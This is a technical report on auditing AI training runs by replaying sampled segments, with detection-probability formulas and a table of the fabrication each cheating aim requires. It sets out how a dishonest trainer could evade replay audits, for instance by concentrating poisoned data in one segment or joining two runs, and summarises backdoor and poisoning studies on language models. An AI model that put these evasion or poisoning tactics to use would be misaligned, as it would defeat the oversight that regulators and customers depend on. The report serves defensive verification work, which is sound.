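# How many training segments to replay: detection probability and cost in audits of AI training runs

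## How replaying sampled segments checks a training log

Sampled replay checks whether an AI developer, here called the trainer, trained a model as declared. The trainer keeps a log of the training run and saves copies of the model at regular intervals. An inspector picks some of those intervals at random, repeats the logged computation for them, and compares the results with the saved copies. Close agreement is evidence that the logged computation took place. If there is a clear mismatch, something is wrong, due to either fraud or a fault.

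A regulator that limits a run's computing power or training data might want to check that the developer kept to those limits. A company that outsources its training to a cloud provider might want to check that the provider did the work. Neither can learn much by testing the finished model. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) manipulated 100 steps of a 10,000-step run for each of ten images that they wanted an image classifier to get wrong. All ten attacks worked, yet the classifier's accuracy on its standard test fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. An inspector has to examine the training itself to find that kind of tampering.

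### Steps, checkpoints and logs

A neural network computes its outputs from a large set of numbers, its weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. It proceeds in optimizer steps. In one step the software runs a batch of training examples through the model, measures the error on them (the loss), works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little (the gradient), and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

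Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇Lₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

where Wₜ stands for the weights after step t, Lₜ for the loss on that step's batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Optimizers such as Adam use a more elaborate rule and keep running averages of past gradients. Those averages, the optimizer state, affect the next step as much as the weights do.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything the trainer needs to resume the run at a given step. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), it contains the weights, the optimizer state, the order of the batches and the state of the random process that alters training images. Developers of large models already save checkpoints routinely. The steps between two neighbouring checkpoints form a segment.

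The log contains the checkpoints, the training data in the order it was used, the code, the random seeds, and settings such as the learning rate. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call such a record a training transcript. An inspector can use it to compute, from any logged checkpoint, what the next one should be.

From here on, this report uses one example run with illustrative figures. The run has 200,000 optimizer steps, divided into 2,000 segments of 100 steps. Each checkpoint takes up 10 TB, which corresponds to a model of roughly 830 billion parameters at 12 bytes per parameter (four for the weight and four for each of the two averages that Adam keeps). Replaying one segment takes 0.05% of the run's compute.

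### Why a segment replays almost exactly and a whole run does not

Each training step depends only on the state just before it, the batch, and random choices that the log records. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes training as a Markov process. An inspector who holds the checkpoint at step 73,000 can compute the one at step 73,100 without repeating the first 73,000 steps.

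The inspector's result will usually differ from the logged one in the last digits. Computers round after almost every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from the left gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Chips that train neural networks add long lists of numbers in parallel, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that different hardware adds them in a different order.

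These discrepancies normally stay small over 100 steps but grow over a whole run, because each step starts from the slightly different weights produced by the previous one. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and the same batches. They compared the results with a baseline, the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights and with different batches. The repeated run's final weights were almost that far from the original's, at 0.955 of the baseline. When they replayed single steps from saved weights, the largest discrepancy was about 0.001 of the baseline. Replays of 390 steps, one pass through the training data, still produced discrepancies well below it.

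Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), found that two training runs can produce vastly different models even when their initial parameters differ by a single bit.

Replaying by segments limits the drift because each replay starts from the trainer's own checkpoint. In the example run, rounding differences build up over only 100 steps, however late in the run the segment lies. Exact agreement is a stricter goal. *OPEN-1B* uses the term "bitwise reproducibility" for computations that return the same bits on different hardware, and provides a tool for auditing any step of its own training run on several kinds of commodity chip. With ordinary training software, an inspector has to accept approximate agreement.

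### Why a sample can stand in for the whole run

An inspector could in principle replay all 2,000 segments, but that would take as much compute as the original training. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that audited every run this way would need to spend as much on compute as all AI developers combined. With cryptographic proofs that a computation took place, the inspector wouldn't have to repeat it, but Choi and colleagues judge these proofs impractically slow for training.

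Sampling works because the inspector can test each segment of the log separately. Each one is a claim that the declared training turned one checkpoint into the next. If all 2,000 claims are true, and the chain begins at the declared starting weights and ends at the delivered model, then the declared training produced the model. Testing one claim takes 0.05% of the run's compute.

Suppose the trainer fabricated 200 of the 2,000 segments, meaning that the declared training did not produce the logged end of each from its logged start. A randomly drawn segment then has a one-in-ten chance of being fabricated, and 29 draws have about a 95% chance of including at least one fabricated segment. Replaying those 29 segments takes 1.45% of the run's compute. The trainer must finalize the whole log before anyone knows which segments will be replayed, so it cannot avoid detection by training only those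 segments honestly.

The method is unlikely to catch small frauds. If the trainer had fabricated a single segment, the same 29 replays would have a 1.45% chance of finding it. Choi and colleagues accept this limitation because an inspector who does much less work than the trainer will almost certainly miss a log that is false about only a few data points. Sampled replay can find fabrication that covers a substantial share of the run. Whether that is good enough depends on the rule the inspector has to enforce.

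### One audit, from log to verdict

Before training begins, the parties agree on what counts as an honest run. In Su and colleagues' scheme, the customer publishes the initial model, the dataset, the training rule, the random seeds and the segment length, so both sides can work out which batch belongs to each step. In the example run, the trainer then trains the model and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps.

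When the run ends, the trainer commits to the log by handing over a short cryptographic fingerprint of it, which will expose any later change to a checkpoint. The trainer keeps the checkpoints themselves for now.

The next step is to draw the segments at random. The randomness must not have existed when the trainer made the commitment. Otherwise, the trainer could have computed the chosen segments honestly and invented the others. Nguyen and colleagues suggest taking the randomness from the next block of a public ledger. Suppose the draw includes the segment from step 73,000 to step 73,100. The trainer hands over that segment's starting checkpoint, batches and logged end, and the inspector checks them all against the fingerprint.

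To replay a segment, the inspector loads the starting checkpoint and runs the 100 steps. This requires hardware that can reproduce the trainer's computation, and it exposes weights and data that the trainer may want to keep secret. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a cluster of chips that both parties trust, cut off from outside networks, where the replay can run without the inspector seeing the weights or data.

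The inspector now has two versions of the checkpoint at step 73,100 and needs a measure of how far apart they are. Nguyen and colleagues divide the gap between them by the distance that the weights travelled during the replay:

e = ‖R − E‖ / ‖R − S‖

Here S is the starting checkpoint, E the logged end, R the replayed end, and the double bars denote the length of the difference between two sets of weights. An honest segment should give a value near zero. If the trainer skipped the segment and filed the starting checkpoint again as its end, then E equals S and the value is exactly 1. The inspector accepts any value below a tolerance, which honest replays help to set. Su and colleagues instead compare the gradients at E and R, because gradients clearly reveal some tampering that barely shows in the weights.

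In Su and colleagues' commercial arrangement, the provider gets paid and recovers its deposit if every sampled segment passes its comparison. If any segment fails, the provider loses the payment and some or all of the deposit.

A log can pass every replay and still not be the true history of the model. In the crudest case, the trainer declares that the finished weights were the random starting point and that no training had happened yet, which leaves nothing to replay. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists replaying random parts of a workload as one way to check a treaty on AI development, and it adds constraints on what a trainer may declare to address this problem. For instance, requiring the starting weights to come from a known random-number generator rules out this false declaration.

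### Where the method comes from and how far researchers have tested it

Jia and colleagues first proposed replaying segments of a training record to settle disputes over stolen models and to check work done by untrusted machines in distributed training, rather than to help regulators. They reasoned that whoever trained a model has its intermediate states, while a thief with only the final weights would need at least as much computation as the original training to forge a convincing set of them. A judge could therefore test a claim of ownership by rerunning a few segments of the claimant's record. Jia and colleagues tested the scheme on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained on 50,000 small images. Researchers later found ways to forge records that pass the original check.

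Shavit applied the idea to government rules on large training runs. Chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, inspectors examine a sample of chips, and the trainer must produce a log that accounts for each fingerprint. Inspectors test the log by replaying segments of it. The problem is harder in this setting because a company or state that wants to hide a forbidden run might be willing to pay twice the cost of honest training, whereas a thief gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than honest training. Such a trainer also knows the model's true history, which is a good starting point for a false one. The design has open problems, and Shavit left it to others to find secure and efficient ways to check the log.

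Four later systems supply most of the evidence on how replay performs:

- Choi and colleagues combine the replay of a few segments with cheap statistical tests on all of them. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters for 18,000 steps, and also ran the statistical tests on published checkpoints of Pythia language models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters.
- OVIG, which Su and colleagues published in 2026, covers outsourced fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Its largest test model was Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, of which the tests usually trained about 25 million and in one case about 1 billion.
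- Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, fingerprint every update and replay a random 1% of them alongside the training. They worked with GPT-style language models of 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters in September 2026.
- SciCheck, the November 2026 system of Nguyen and colleagues, is meant for scientists who check one another's results. Its test models had between 100,000 and 500,000 parameters, and its authors did not implement the ledger that would hold the commitments.

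None of these tests involved a frontier-scale run. Liu and Sharma trained their 2.02-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, while the large runs Shavit considers occupy hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months. At 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of Liu and Sharma's model takes about 24 GB, roughly 400 times less than one in the example run. The sampling arithmetic applies at any scale, but honest replays may behave differently in larger runs, so an inspector would have to measure that behaviour on the trainer's kind of hardware before trusting a tolerance.

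## Deciding how much fabrication the audit must catch

Before drawing a sample, an inspector has to decide the smallest fraud the audit must catch. Let D be the number of fabricated segments in a run and f the fraction of segments that are fabricated. In the example run of 2,000 segments, D = 20 gives f = 1%. Halving the f that an audit must catch roughly doubles the number of replays, so an overly strict target requires many unnecessary replays, while a target that is too lax can miss fraud the rule was meant to stop.

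The existing proposals don't specify how much fabrication an audit must catch. Choi and colleagues list six things an inspector might want to establish, such as whether a model trained on more data than its developer declared. A test for this succeeds if it detects training on more than k times the declared data, but the inspector has to choose k. Shavit defines a false log as one that differs from the true log by at least some distance, but doesn't specify that distance.

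One way to choose f is to start from what the trainer stands to gain. Shavit assumes a trainer who breaks a rule only if it can still appear compliant. Such a trainer will fabricate as few segments as its aim requires, so that minimum is the f the audit must catch. The minimum grows with the gain for some aims, but for others a single false segment is enough, however large the gain.

### Claiming training that never happened

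A trainer might skip part of the declared training and invent the missing checkpoints. A cloud provider could bill a customer for 200,000 steps and run only 180,000. A developer bound by a treaty could declare that its chips spent a month on a permitted run when some were training a forbidden model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists partial re-running as one way to confirm that a declared use of compute took place. Such confirmation would let data centres continue permitted work under a ban on large training runs.

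In both cases, each fabricated segment frees only the compute that the segment would have used. A trainer that wants to hide H operations behind a declared run of C operations therefore needs

f = H / C

Hiding 10²⁵ operations behind a run of 10²⁷ requires fabricating f = 1% of the run, or 20 segments in the example. That is enough compute to train a serious model. In 2023, Shavit projected that a 280-billion-parameter model trained on an amount of data well matched to its size would take 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The true minimum f is slightly above 1%, because inventing plausible checkpoints also takes some compute.

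Once a rule sets the smallest hidden run that matters, the same formula gives the fraction f that the audit has to catch. That fraction is 10% for a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations and 0.1%, or two segments, for one of 10²⁴. At this scale, one segment represents 5 × 10²³ operations, more than the 3.14 × 10²³ that Shavit lists for all of the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

A limit stated in operations gets harder to enforce as declared runs grow, since 10²⁵ operations are only 0.1% of a run of 10²⁸. A trainer could get the same effect by splitting the fraud across runs. Taking 10²⁴ operations from each of ten declared runs of 10²⁷ would also total 10²⁵, but f would be only 0.1% in each. The inspector should therefore pool all of a trainer's declared runs and set f for the total.

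Cutting corners inside a segment is a worse bargain for the trainer than skipping it. If each false segment saves only a share r of its compute, the trainer has to falsify more of them:

f = H / (rC)

Su and colleagues tested a provider that processed only nine of the ten parts of each declared batch. This saves about a tenth of the work on each falsified segment, so the provider would have to falsify 10% of the segments to free 1% of the run's compute. They also tested reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision than declared, and altering the input data. In each test they falsified 200 of 1,000 segments and replayed all 1,000. On all four models, the replays exposed every false segment and rejected no honest one. An inspector can therefore plan for r = 1, where the trainer skips segments entirely, and the resulting sample will also cover shortcuts like these.

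Some gains from fabrication are too small to justify paying for the replays that would catch them. Shavit notes that a model's loss improves at best logarithmically with compute, so failing to catch a run that exceeds a compute limit by less than a factor of two may have limited consequences. Overbilling a customer by 0.1% gains only 0.1% of the price, and a penalty clause can deter that more cheaply than thousands of replays. But Shavit's argument is about making one model somewhat larger than allowed, and doesn't apply to a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, which may be a small fraction of the declared compute and still produce a complete second model.

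### Training on undeclared data

A trainer might do all of the declared training and also train on data it leaves out of the log. According to Choi and colleagues, it could do this to secretly improve the model's capabilities, to use restricted data, or to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. The trainer can put the extra data into one segment or spread it over many, which determines f.

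Choi and colleagues tested the concentrated version on their GPT-2 run, which had 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). They altered one segment, either the first, the tenth or the last. In some runs they enlarged that segment by 50% with web text from the same collection, which added about 2.8% to the whole run's data. In others they enlarged it by 5% with computer code from GitHub, which added about 0.3%.

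They then applied two checks that take little compute and cover the whole log. The first relies on memorisation. A model does slightly better on examples it has just seen, so each checkpoint should show an unusually low loss on the data of the segment before it. This check showed no difference, even with 50% more data than declared, because the model had trained on everything declared and an inspector cannot test for examples it doesn't know about. Liu and Sharma raise the same objection to memorisation checks in general.

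The second check measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints. Both additions produced a visible spike at the altered segment, which the inspector could then replay.

A trainer could avoid the spike in two obvious ways, but each exposes it to another check. It could leave out as much declared data as it adds, but then the memorisation check applies, because the model never saw some of the declared examples. Choi and colleagues simulated omissions of 5%, 50% and 95% of a segment, and testing 1% of the data was enough to distinguish even the 5% omission from honest training. Or the trainer could add a little data to every segment, so that none stands out. Then f is close to 100%, and almost any random replay will land on an altered segment. Choi and colleagues include some randomly chosen replays in their protocol for this reason.

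The two checks together put a floor under f. Suppose additions of up to a share a of a segment's data escape the movement check. A trainer that wants to add undeclared data amounting to a share A of the run's total must then alter at least

f = A / a

of the segments. If a is 5%, adding 1% to the run's data means altering 20% of the segments, or 400 in the example run. Adding 0.1% means altering 2%, or 40 segments.

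The value of a is the weak point, because Choi and colleagues detected both of the additions they tried but did not look for the smallest detectable one. That minimum probably varies with the model, the kind of data and the segment length, so an inspector would have to measure it. Choi and colleagues also concede that a modest addition within a few segments would get past their defences, so the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

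How much a small addition benefits the trainer depends on its purpose. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how far planted text shifts a model's preference between two entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, planted text raised how often the model preferred the favoured entity by 3.0 percentage points when it made up 0.001% of the training tokens, by 9.5 points at 0.01%, and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. A hundred times as much text produced about six times the effect. Later training to follow instructions weakened the shift, especially in larger models. Those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of it, while the smallest kept about 40%.

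If a is 5%, undeclared text making up 0.1% of the example run's data would have to be spread over 40 segments, so a random sample could include some of them. Text making up 0.001% would fit into one segment and take up only 2% of its data.

### Changing one narrow behaviour

When the trainer wants to change only a few of the model's responses, the gain hardly depends on f. Each of the ten image misclassifications that Su and colleagues produced took 100 steps, or 1% of the run, so all ten took at most 10%. They repeated the test on the language model Qwen3-4B and again succeeded in all ten attempts. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token rose by 0.024 percentage points.

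If the 100 steps fall within one segment, D = 1 for each target. If 100 steps are also enough in the example run, f would be 0.05%. Su and colleagues didn't test a run that long, and further honest training might undo some of the change. A trainer that wants many such changes runs a much higher risk of detection, because a random sample can easily include at least one of ten altered segments out of a hundred.

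Results on data poisoning suggest that the amount of tampering needed may not grow with the size of the training run. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to try to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

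If 250 documents were scattered at random over the example run, they would land in about 235 different segments. If the trainer left them out of the log, f would be nearly 12%, but the audit could still miss the omission. Most of the affected segments would contain only one extra document, of around 1,700 tokens, among billions of tokens. That document may move the weights by less than ordinary rounding differences do, in which case a replay would find nothing wrong. The fabricated fraction is therefore useful as a target only if the inspector can recognise a false segment when replaying it.

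The tampering can also be concentrated in a few training steps, which fit easily into one segment. In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from three points in its 143,000-step run, and four steps on poisoned data produced a strong effect at each point. After five poisoned steps near the end of the run, continued clean training weakened the effect only slowly, and the model's scores on standard benchmarks stayed within about one percentage point of the original's.

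The evidence is mixed on whether such changes survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. They did not survive in the tests by Souly and colleagues, which used fairly small models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, obtained a lasting effect with more poisoned text. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that issue computer commands. For 92.7% of requests containing one type of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. With another type of trigger, the figure was 10.5%. The poisoned models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

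Some effect remained when Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. A reliable and lasting change may therefore take far more data than the 250-document figure suggests, but an inspector can't assume that it does.

Both studies consider outsiders who plant text on the public web. A trainer that unknowingly collects this text, trains on it and logs it has fabricated nothing, so every segment replays correctly and f is zero. Only an examination of the data itself could reveal the planted text. Replay is useful when the trainer itself tampers with the run and keeps the poisoned data out of the log, in which case f can be as small as one segment.

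### Joining two real runs

The largest gain for the least fabrication comes from joining the records of two genuine runs. Suppose the log of the example run shows the first 1,000 segments of run A, then one false transition, then the last 999 segments of run B, which produced the delivered model. Of the 2,000 logged segments, 1,999 replay correctly because real training produced them. But the log omits the true first half of run B, which could have used any data and any amount of compute. One false segment is enough to hide half of the model's history, so D = 1 and f = 0.05%.

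A random sample would almost certainly miss it: 95% confidence would require 1,900 replays.

Checks on the whole log do much better, because two separately trained models are far apart. Choi and colleagues simulated a log that switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The distance between neighbouring checkpoints jumped at the switch. The memorisation check also exposed the switch, because models normally retain faint traces of data from several segments back, and these traces stopped abruptly there. Choi and colleagues also simulated a trainer that replaces the jump with a gradual transition over several checkpoints. The intermediate checkpoints failed the memorisation check, since no training had produced them.

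These checks require the log to form an unbroken chain. In the scheme of Su and colleagues, the same saved state ends one segment and starts the next. If the trainer could supply the two states separately, it could hide a break in the chain between segments, and D would be zero.

Shavit describes a related trick that requires no false segments, even when the chain is unbroken. A trainer could declare one long run as several short ones, each starting from the previous one's final weights, so that none exceeds a limit on compute. Every segment would replay correctly. The rule that starting weights must come from a known random-number generator also prevents this trick.

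Joining also shows where the formula f = H / C stops applying. The formula covers only compute that the trainer claims to have spent on the run but did not. A single false segment can hide any amount of compute that went into the model without appearing in the log. The formula becomes relevant again if the inspector also accounts for the trainer's chips, as in Shavit's scheme. The hidden half of run B must have occupied chips for some time, and unless the trainer has chips that nobody knows about, the trainer has to claim that they were doing something else. These false claims then grow in proportion to the compute they hide.

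### Choosing the target

An inspector should choose f to catch cheating whose gain grows with the number of false segments, and use other methods against the rest. Under a rule against hidden runs of 10²⁵ operations, 1% is a sensible target for the example run. Tightening it to 0.05% to cover joined runs would mean replaying almost every segment to find a fraud that comparing neighbouring checkpoints exposes with far less computation. No such substitute exists for narrow changes in behaviour. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot detect small modifications to the weights, which could be enough to insert a backdoor.

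The table gives the smallest f for each aim in the example run, assuming the run uses 10²⁷ operations. Where the trainer adds data, we also assume that additions of up to 5% of a segment's data escape the movement check.

| Trainer's aim | Least f (segments) | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Skip a tenth of the training to save money | 10% (200) | Random replay |
| Hide 10²⁵ operations used elsewhere | 1% (20) | Random replay |
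| Add undeclared data equal to 1% of the run's total, spread out to avoid a spike | 20% (400) | Random replay, if it can recognise a 5% addition to a segment |
| Add a large amount of undeclared data to one segment | 0.05% (1) | Check on the whole log: movement of the weights |
| Add a small amount of undeclared data to one segment | 0.05% (1) | Neither |
| Change one narrow behaviour | 0.05% (1) | Neither |
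| Train on poisoned documents that the log declares | 0 | Neither; requires examining the data |
| Join two real runs | 0.05% (1) | Check on the whole log: movement of the weights and memorisation |
| Declare one long run as several short ones | 0 | Check on the whole log: origin of the starting weights |

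## Calculating how many segments to replay

After choosing f, the smallest fabricated fraction the audit must catch, the inspector chooses a detection probability P, the chance of catching that much fabrication. For a run of a given length, f and P determine the sample size n, the number of segments to replay. With f = 1% and P = 95%, n is about 300 in a very long run and 277 in the example run, assuming that replaying a fabricated segment always exposes it.

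### The basic formula

Suppose the trainer has fabricated a tenth of the segments. One random draw misses them with probability 0.9. Two draws both miss with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and ten draws all miss with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In general, the chance that n draws all miss is

(1 − f)ⁿ

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way to audit fine-tuning by proprietary AI providers, gives an example with the same numbers. If the provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation and the client checks ten blocks, the client detects the tampering about 65% of the time.

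To reach a detection probability P, the chance of missing must fall to 1 − P. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 1 − P and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

rounded up to a whole number. For f = 10% and P = 95%, this is −2.996 / −0.105 = 28.4, so the inspector needs 29 replays. With 28 the chance of missing would be 5.2%, and with 29 it is 4.7%.

| Fabricated fraction f | n for P = 95% | n for P = 99% |
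|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so n is roughly 3/f for a 95% chance of detection and 4.6/f for 99%. Catching a fabrication one tenth the size takes ten times as many replays, but cutting the chance of missing it from 5% to 1% takes only about 50% more. An inspector who runs 100 replays has at least a 95% chance of catching any fabrication that covers about 3% of the run or more.

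This arithmetic predates the current proposals for auditing large training runs. *VeriML* (2019) applied it to training iterations that a customer buys from a cloud service. *GOAT* (2020) used almost the same formula to decide how often a secure processor should recheck training steps run on a faster but untrusted chip.

### Short runs and rare fabrication

The basic formula treats each draw as a fresh pick from the whole log, so the same segment could come up twice. An inspector gains little from replaying a segment twice and will normally draw n different ones. The exact chance of missing all D fabricated segments in a log of N is then

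C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the samples that contain only honest segments, and the denominator counts all possible samples.

For small D, an equivalent form is easier to use. The first fabricated segment is left out of the sample with probability (N − n)/N. If it is left out, the second is also left out with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for all D segments. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of missing every fabricated segment. When D = 1, that chance is 1 − n/N, so 95% detection means replaying 95% of the run, or 1,900 of the 2,000 segments in the example. When D = 2, the inspector must replay at least 1,553 segments, leaving 447 unreplayed, because (447 × 446) / (2,000 × 1,999) is just under 5%.

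The table compares the two formulas for the example run.

| f | D | Basic n, P = 95% | Exact n, P = 95% | Exact n, P = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 29 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 20 | 299 | 277 | 410 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2,995 | 1,553 | 1,800 |
| 0.05% | 1 | 5,990 | 1,900 | 1,980 |

The basic formula can overestimate the number of replays needed, since avoiding repeats can only help the inspector. With D = 20, for example, replaying 299 different segments would give a detection probability of 96.1%. The formula is useless for very rare fabrication, because at f = 0.1% it gives more replays than the run has segments.

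The two formulas differ because each honest segment drawn slightly raises the share of fabricated segments among those left. With D = 200, that share rises from 10% to only 10.1% after 28 honest draws. With D = 20, it rises from 1% to 1.16% after 276. With D = 1, the inspector has to draw half the run before the share doubles, which loses most of the saving from sampling.

For the same reason, n hardly depends on the length of the run as long as f stays fixed and D isn't small. At f = 1% and P = 95%, the inspector needs 258 replays for a run of 1,000 segments, 277 for 2,000, 296 for 20,000 and 298 for 200,000. The International Plant Protection Convention's standard for finding pests in shipments, *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), also distinguishes by size, using the exact formula for small lots and simpler approximations for large ones.

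Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, worked on a similar problem, in which a client wants to know whether a storage company still holds its file. They show that the exact detection probability lies between two simple expressions:

1 − (1 − D/N)ⁿ ≤ P ≤ 1 − (1 − D/(N − n + 1))ⁿ

For 277 draws and D = 20 in the example run, the lower and upper limits on the detection probability are 93.8% and 96.1%. In the paper's example, the company has corrupted 1% of a file of 10,000 blocks, and checking 460 random blocks detects the corruption with more than 99% probability. By the exact formula, 448 blocks are enough for 99%.

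Ateniese and colleagues also found that spot checks fail when the company has corrupted only one block. They propose storing the file with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy that can repair a small amount of damage. A company that wants to destroy data then has to corrupt many blocks, and spot checks will probably find some of them. Training logs have no obvious equivalent, because later segments don't repair a false one. Without such redundancy, an inspector looking for a single false item has to check almost everything, as *BioZero* (2024) also concludes for a system that verifies biometric data.

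The length of the run does matter if the rule sets a fixed amount of hidden compute instead of a fraction. Twenty fabricated segments are 1% of a 2,000-segment run but only 0.1% of a 20,000-segment run, and detecting them in the longer run takes about 2,780 replays. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), which analyses tampering with the files of compressed language models, gives the general rule that the number of checks grows in proportion to N/D.

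Splitting a fraud across several runs has the same effect. If a trainer fabricates two segments in each of ten example runs, replaying 277 segments of any one run has only a 26% chance of finding either. An inspector who replays 277 segments in every run has about a 95% chance of catching the trainer at least once. That takes 2,770 replays, nearly the same as for one run of 20,000 segments. Pooling a trainer's runs therefore doesn't reduce the work needed to catch a fixed amount of hidden compute, but it lets the inspector see how much is needed.

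### When a replay can miss a fabricated segment

Replaying a fabricated segment may not expose it, usually because the discrepancy is smaller than the tolerance. Let q be the sensitivity, the chance that the inspector recognises a fabricated segment after replaying it. Each draw now succeeds only if it lands on a fabricated segment and the replay reveals the fabrication, which happens with probability fq. The formula becomes

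n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − fq)

For f = 1% and P = 95%, a sensitivity of 90% raises n from 299 to 332, and a sensitivity of 50% doubles it to 598. In the example run, with D = 20 and q = 50%, 557 replays are enough.

Veterinarians use the same calculation to show that a population is free of a disease. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, lists the inputs as population size, the lowest prevalence the survey must detect, the desired confidence and test sensitivity. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes a survey for African swine fever on an island in Timor-Leste. With a population of 5,000, a test sensitivity of 98% and a target prevalence of 10%, the planners needed 29 samples for 95% confidence. The basic formula with q = 98% gives 30, and the finite population accounts for the difference.

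Lower sensitivity can be worth accepting if each check then takes much less computation. *GOAT* considers a randomised test of matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. For two matrices with m rows and columns, the test takes on the order of m² operations, compared with m³ for repeating the multiplication, but it has some chance α of missing an error. The formula above then applies with q = 1 − α. A check that detects only half of all fabricated segments needs about twice as many draws, but if each check takes a tenth of the computation, the total falls by about four fifths. *SEDULity* (2025), a proposal for blockchains that reward participants for training models, likewise has a basic version with a sensitivity of 1 and a variant with a sensitivity of one half.

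Extra draws cannot always make up for low sensitivity. Even if the inspector replays the whole run once, the detection probability is only

1 − (1 − q)ᴰ

With q = 50%, that is 50% for one fabricated segment and 75% for two. It passes 95% only at D = 5.

The formula also assumes that the inspector has a separate chance of recognising each fabricated segment, but a trainer who uses the same trick throughout might escape in every segment or in none. Suppose an inspector thinks there is an even chance that a certain shortcut stays within the tolerance. The detection probability then cannot exceed 50%, because if the shortcut does stay within the tolerance, every replay will miss it. The formula would therefore overstate the chance of detection if the inspector entered q = 50% and replayed 598 segments. Only a more sensitive comparison can raise the 50% limit. An inspector should therefore measure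 q separately for each kind of cheating. It was 100% for the four shortcuts that Su and colleagues tested.

Larger samples also increase the risk of accusing an honest trainer, so a false rejection rate that looks negligible for one segment can be a serious problem in an audit of several hundred. Su and colleagues calculate this risk with the exact formula, replacing D with the number of honest segments that would fail the comparison because of numerical differences. If two of the 2,000 honest segments in the example run would fail, a sample of 277 has a 26% chance of including at least one of them.

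### Selecting each segment independently

Instead of drawing a fixed number of segments, the inspector can decide on each one separately, replaying it with a fixed probability p. The chance of missing all D fabricated segments is then

(1 − pq)ᴰ

The formula no longer depends on the length of the run. To catch D = 20 with 95% probability and perfect sensitivity, p must be 13.9%. In the example run, that means 278 replays on average, almost the same as with a fixed sample. The actual number varies by chance, usually between about 250 and 310, so the inspector needs some spare capacity.

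At a selection rate of p, a trainer can expect to fabricate about 1/p segments before the inspector selects one, whatever the length of the run. At p = 1%, the first fabricated segment that the inspector selects will be, on average, the hundredth fabricated segment in the log. It will be among the first 69 half the time, and after the 299th about 5% of the time. In the example run, 100 segments are 5% of the compute, so a 1% rate would be far too low to enforce a target of f = 1%.

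Independent selection is also safer when the inspector draws segments during training. Nguyen and colleagues point out a weakness in their own design, which reveals a fixed total of ten draws in stages, after each pass through the training data. Once all ten have appeared, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. If each segment has its own independent chance of selection, the trainer learns nothing about future draws from past ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this rule for a later version of their system.

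Liu and Sharma select independently, but they select single optimizer steps rather than longer segments. Suppose a trainer fabricates 20 whole segments of the example run, or 2,000 steps. Replaying a random 1% of the segments misses the fraud 82% of the time. Replaying a random 1% of the steps takes the same compute, but the chance of missing all 2,000 fabricated steps is about two in a billion. However, the trainer must preserve or fingerprint the state at every step.

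Liu and Sharma tested a 1% replay rate by inserting, removing or replacing training data at places spread evenly over the run. Their system almost always detected the changes when the amount of altered data reached levels that earlier research had found enough to poison a model. The detection rates closely matched the theory. A concentrated attack would be much harder to detect. Souly and colleagues obtained a strong effect with four consecutive poisoned steps, and at a 1% rate the chance of selecting any of the four is only 4%.

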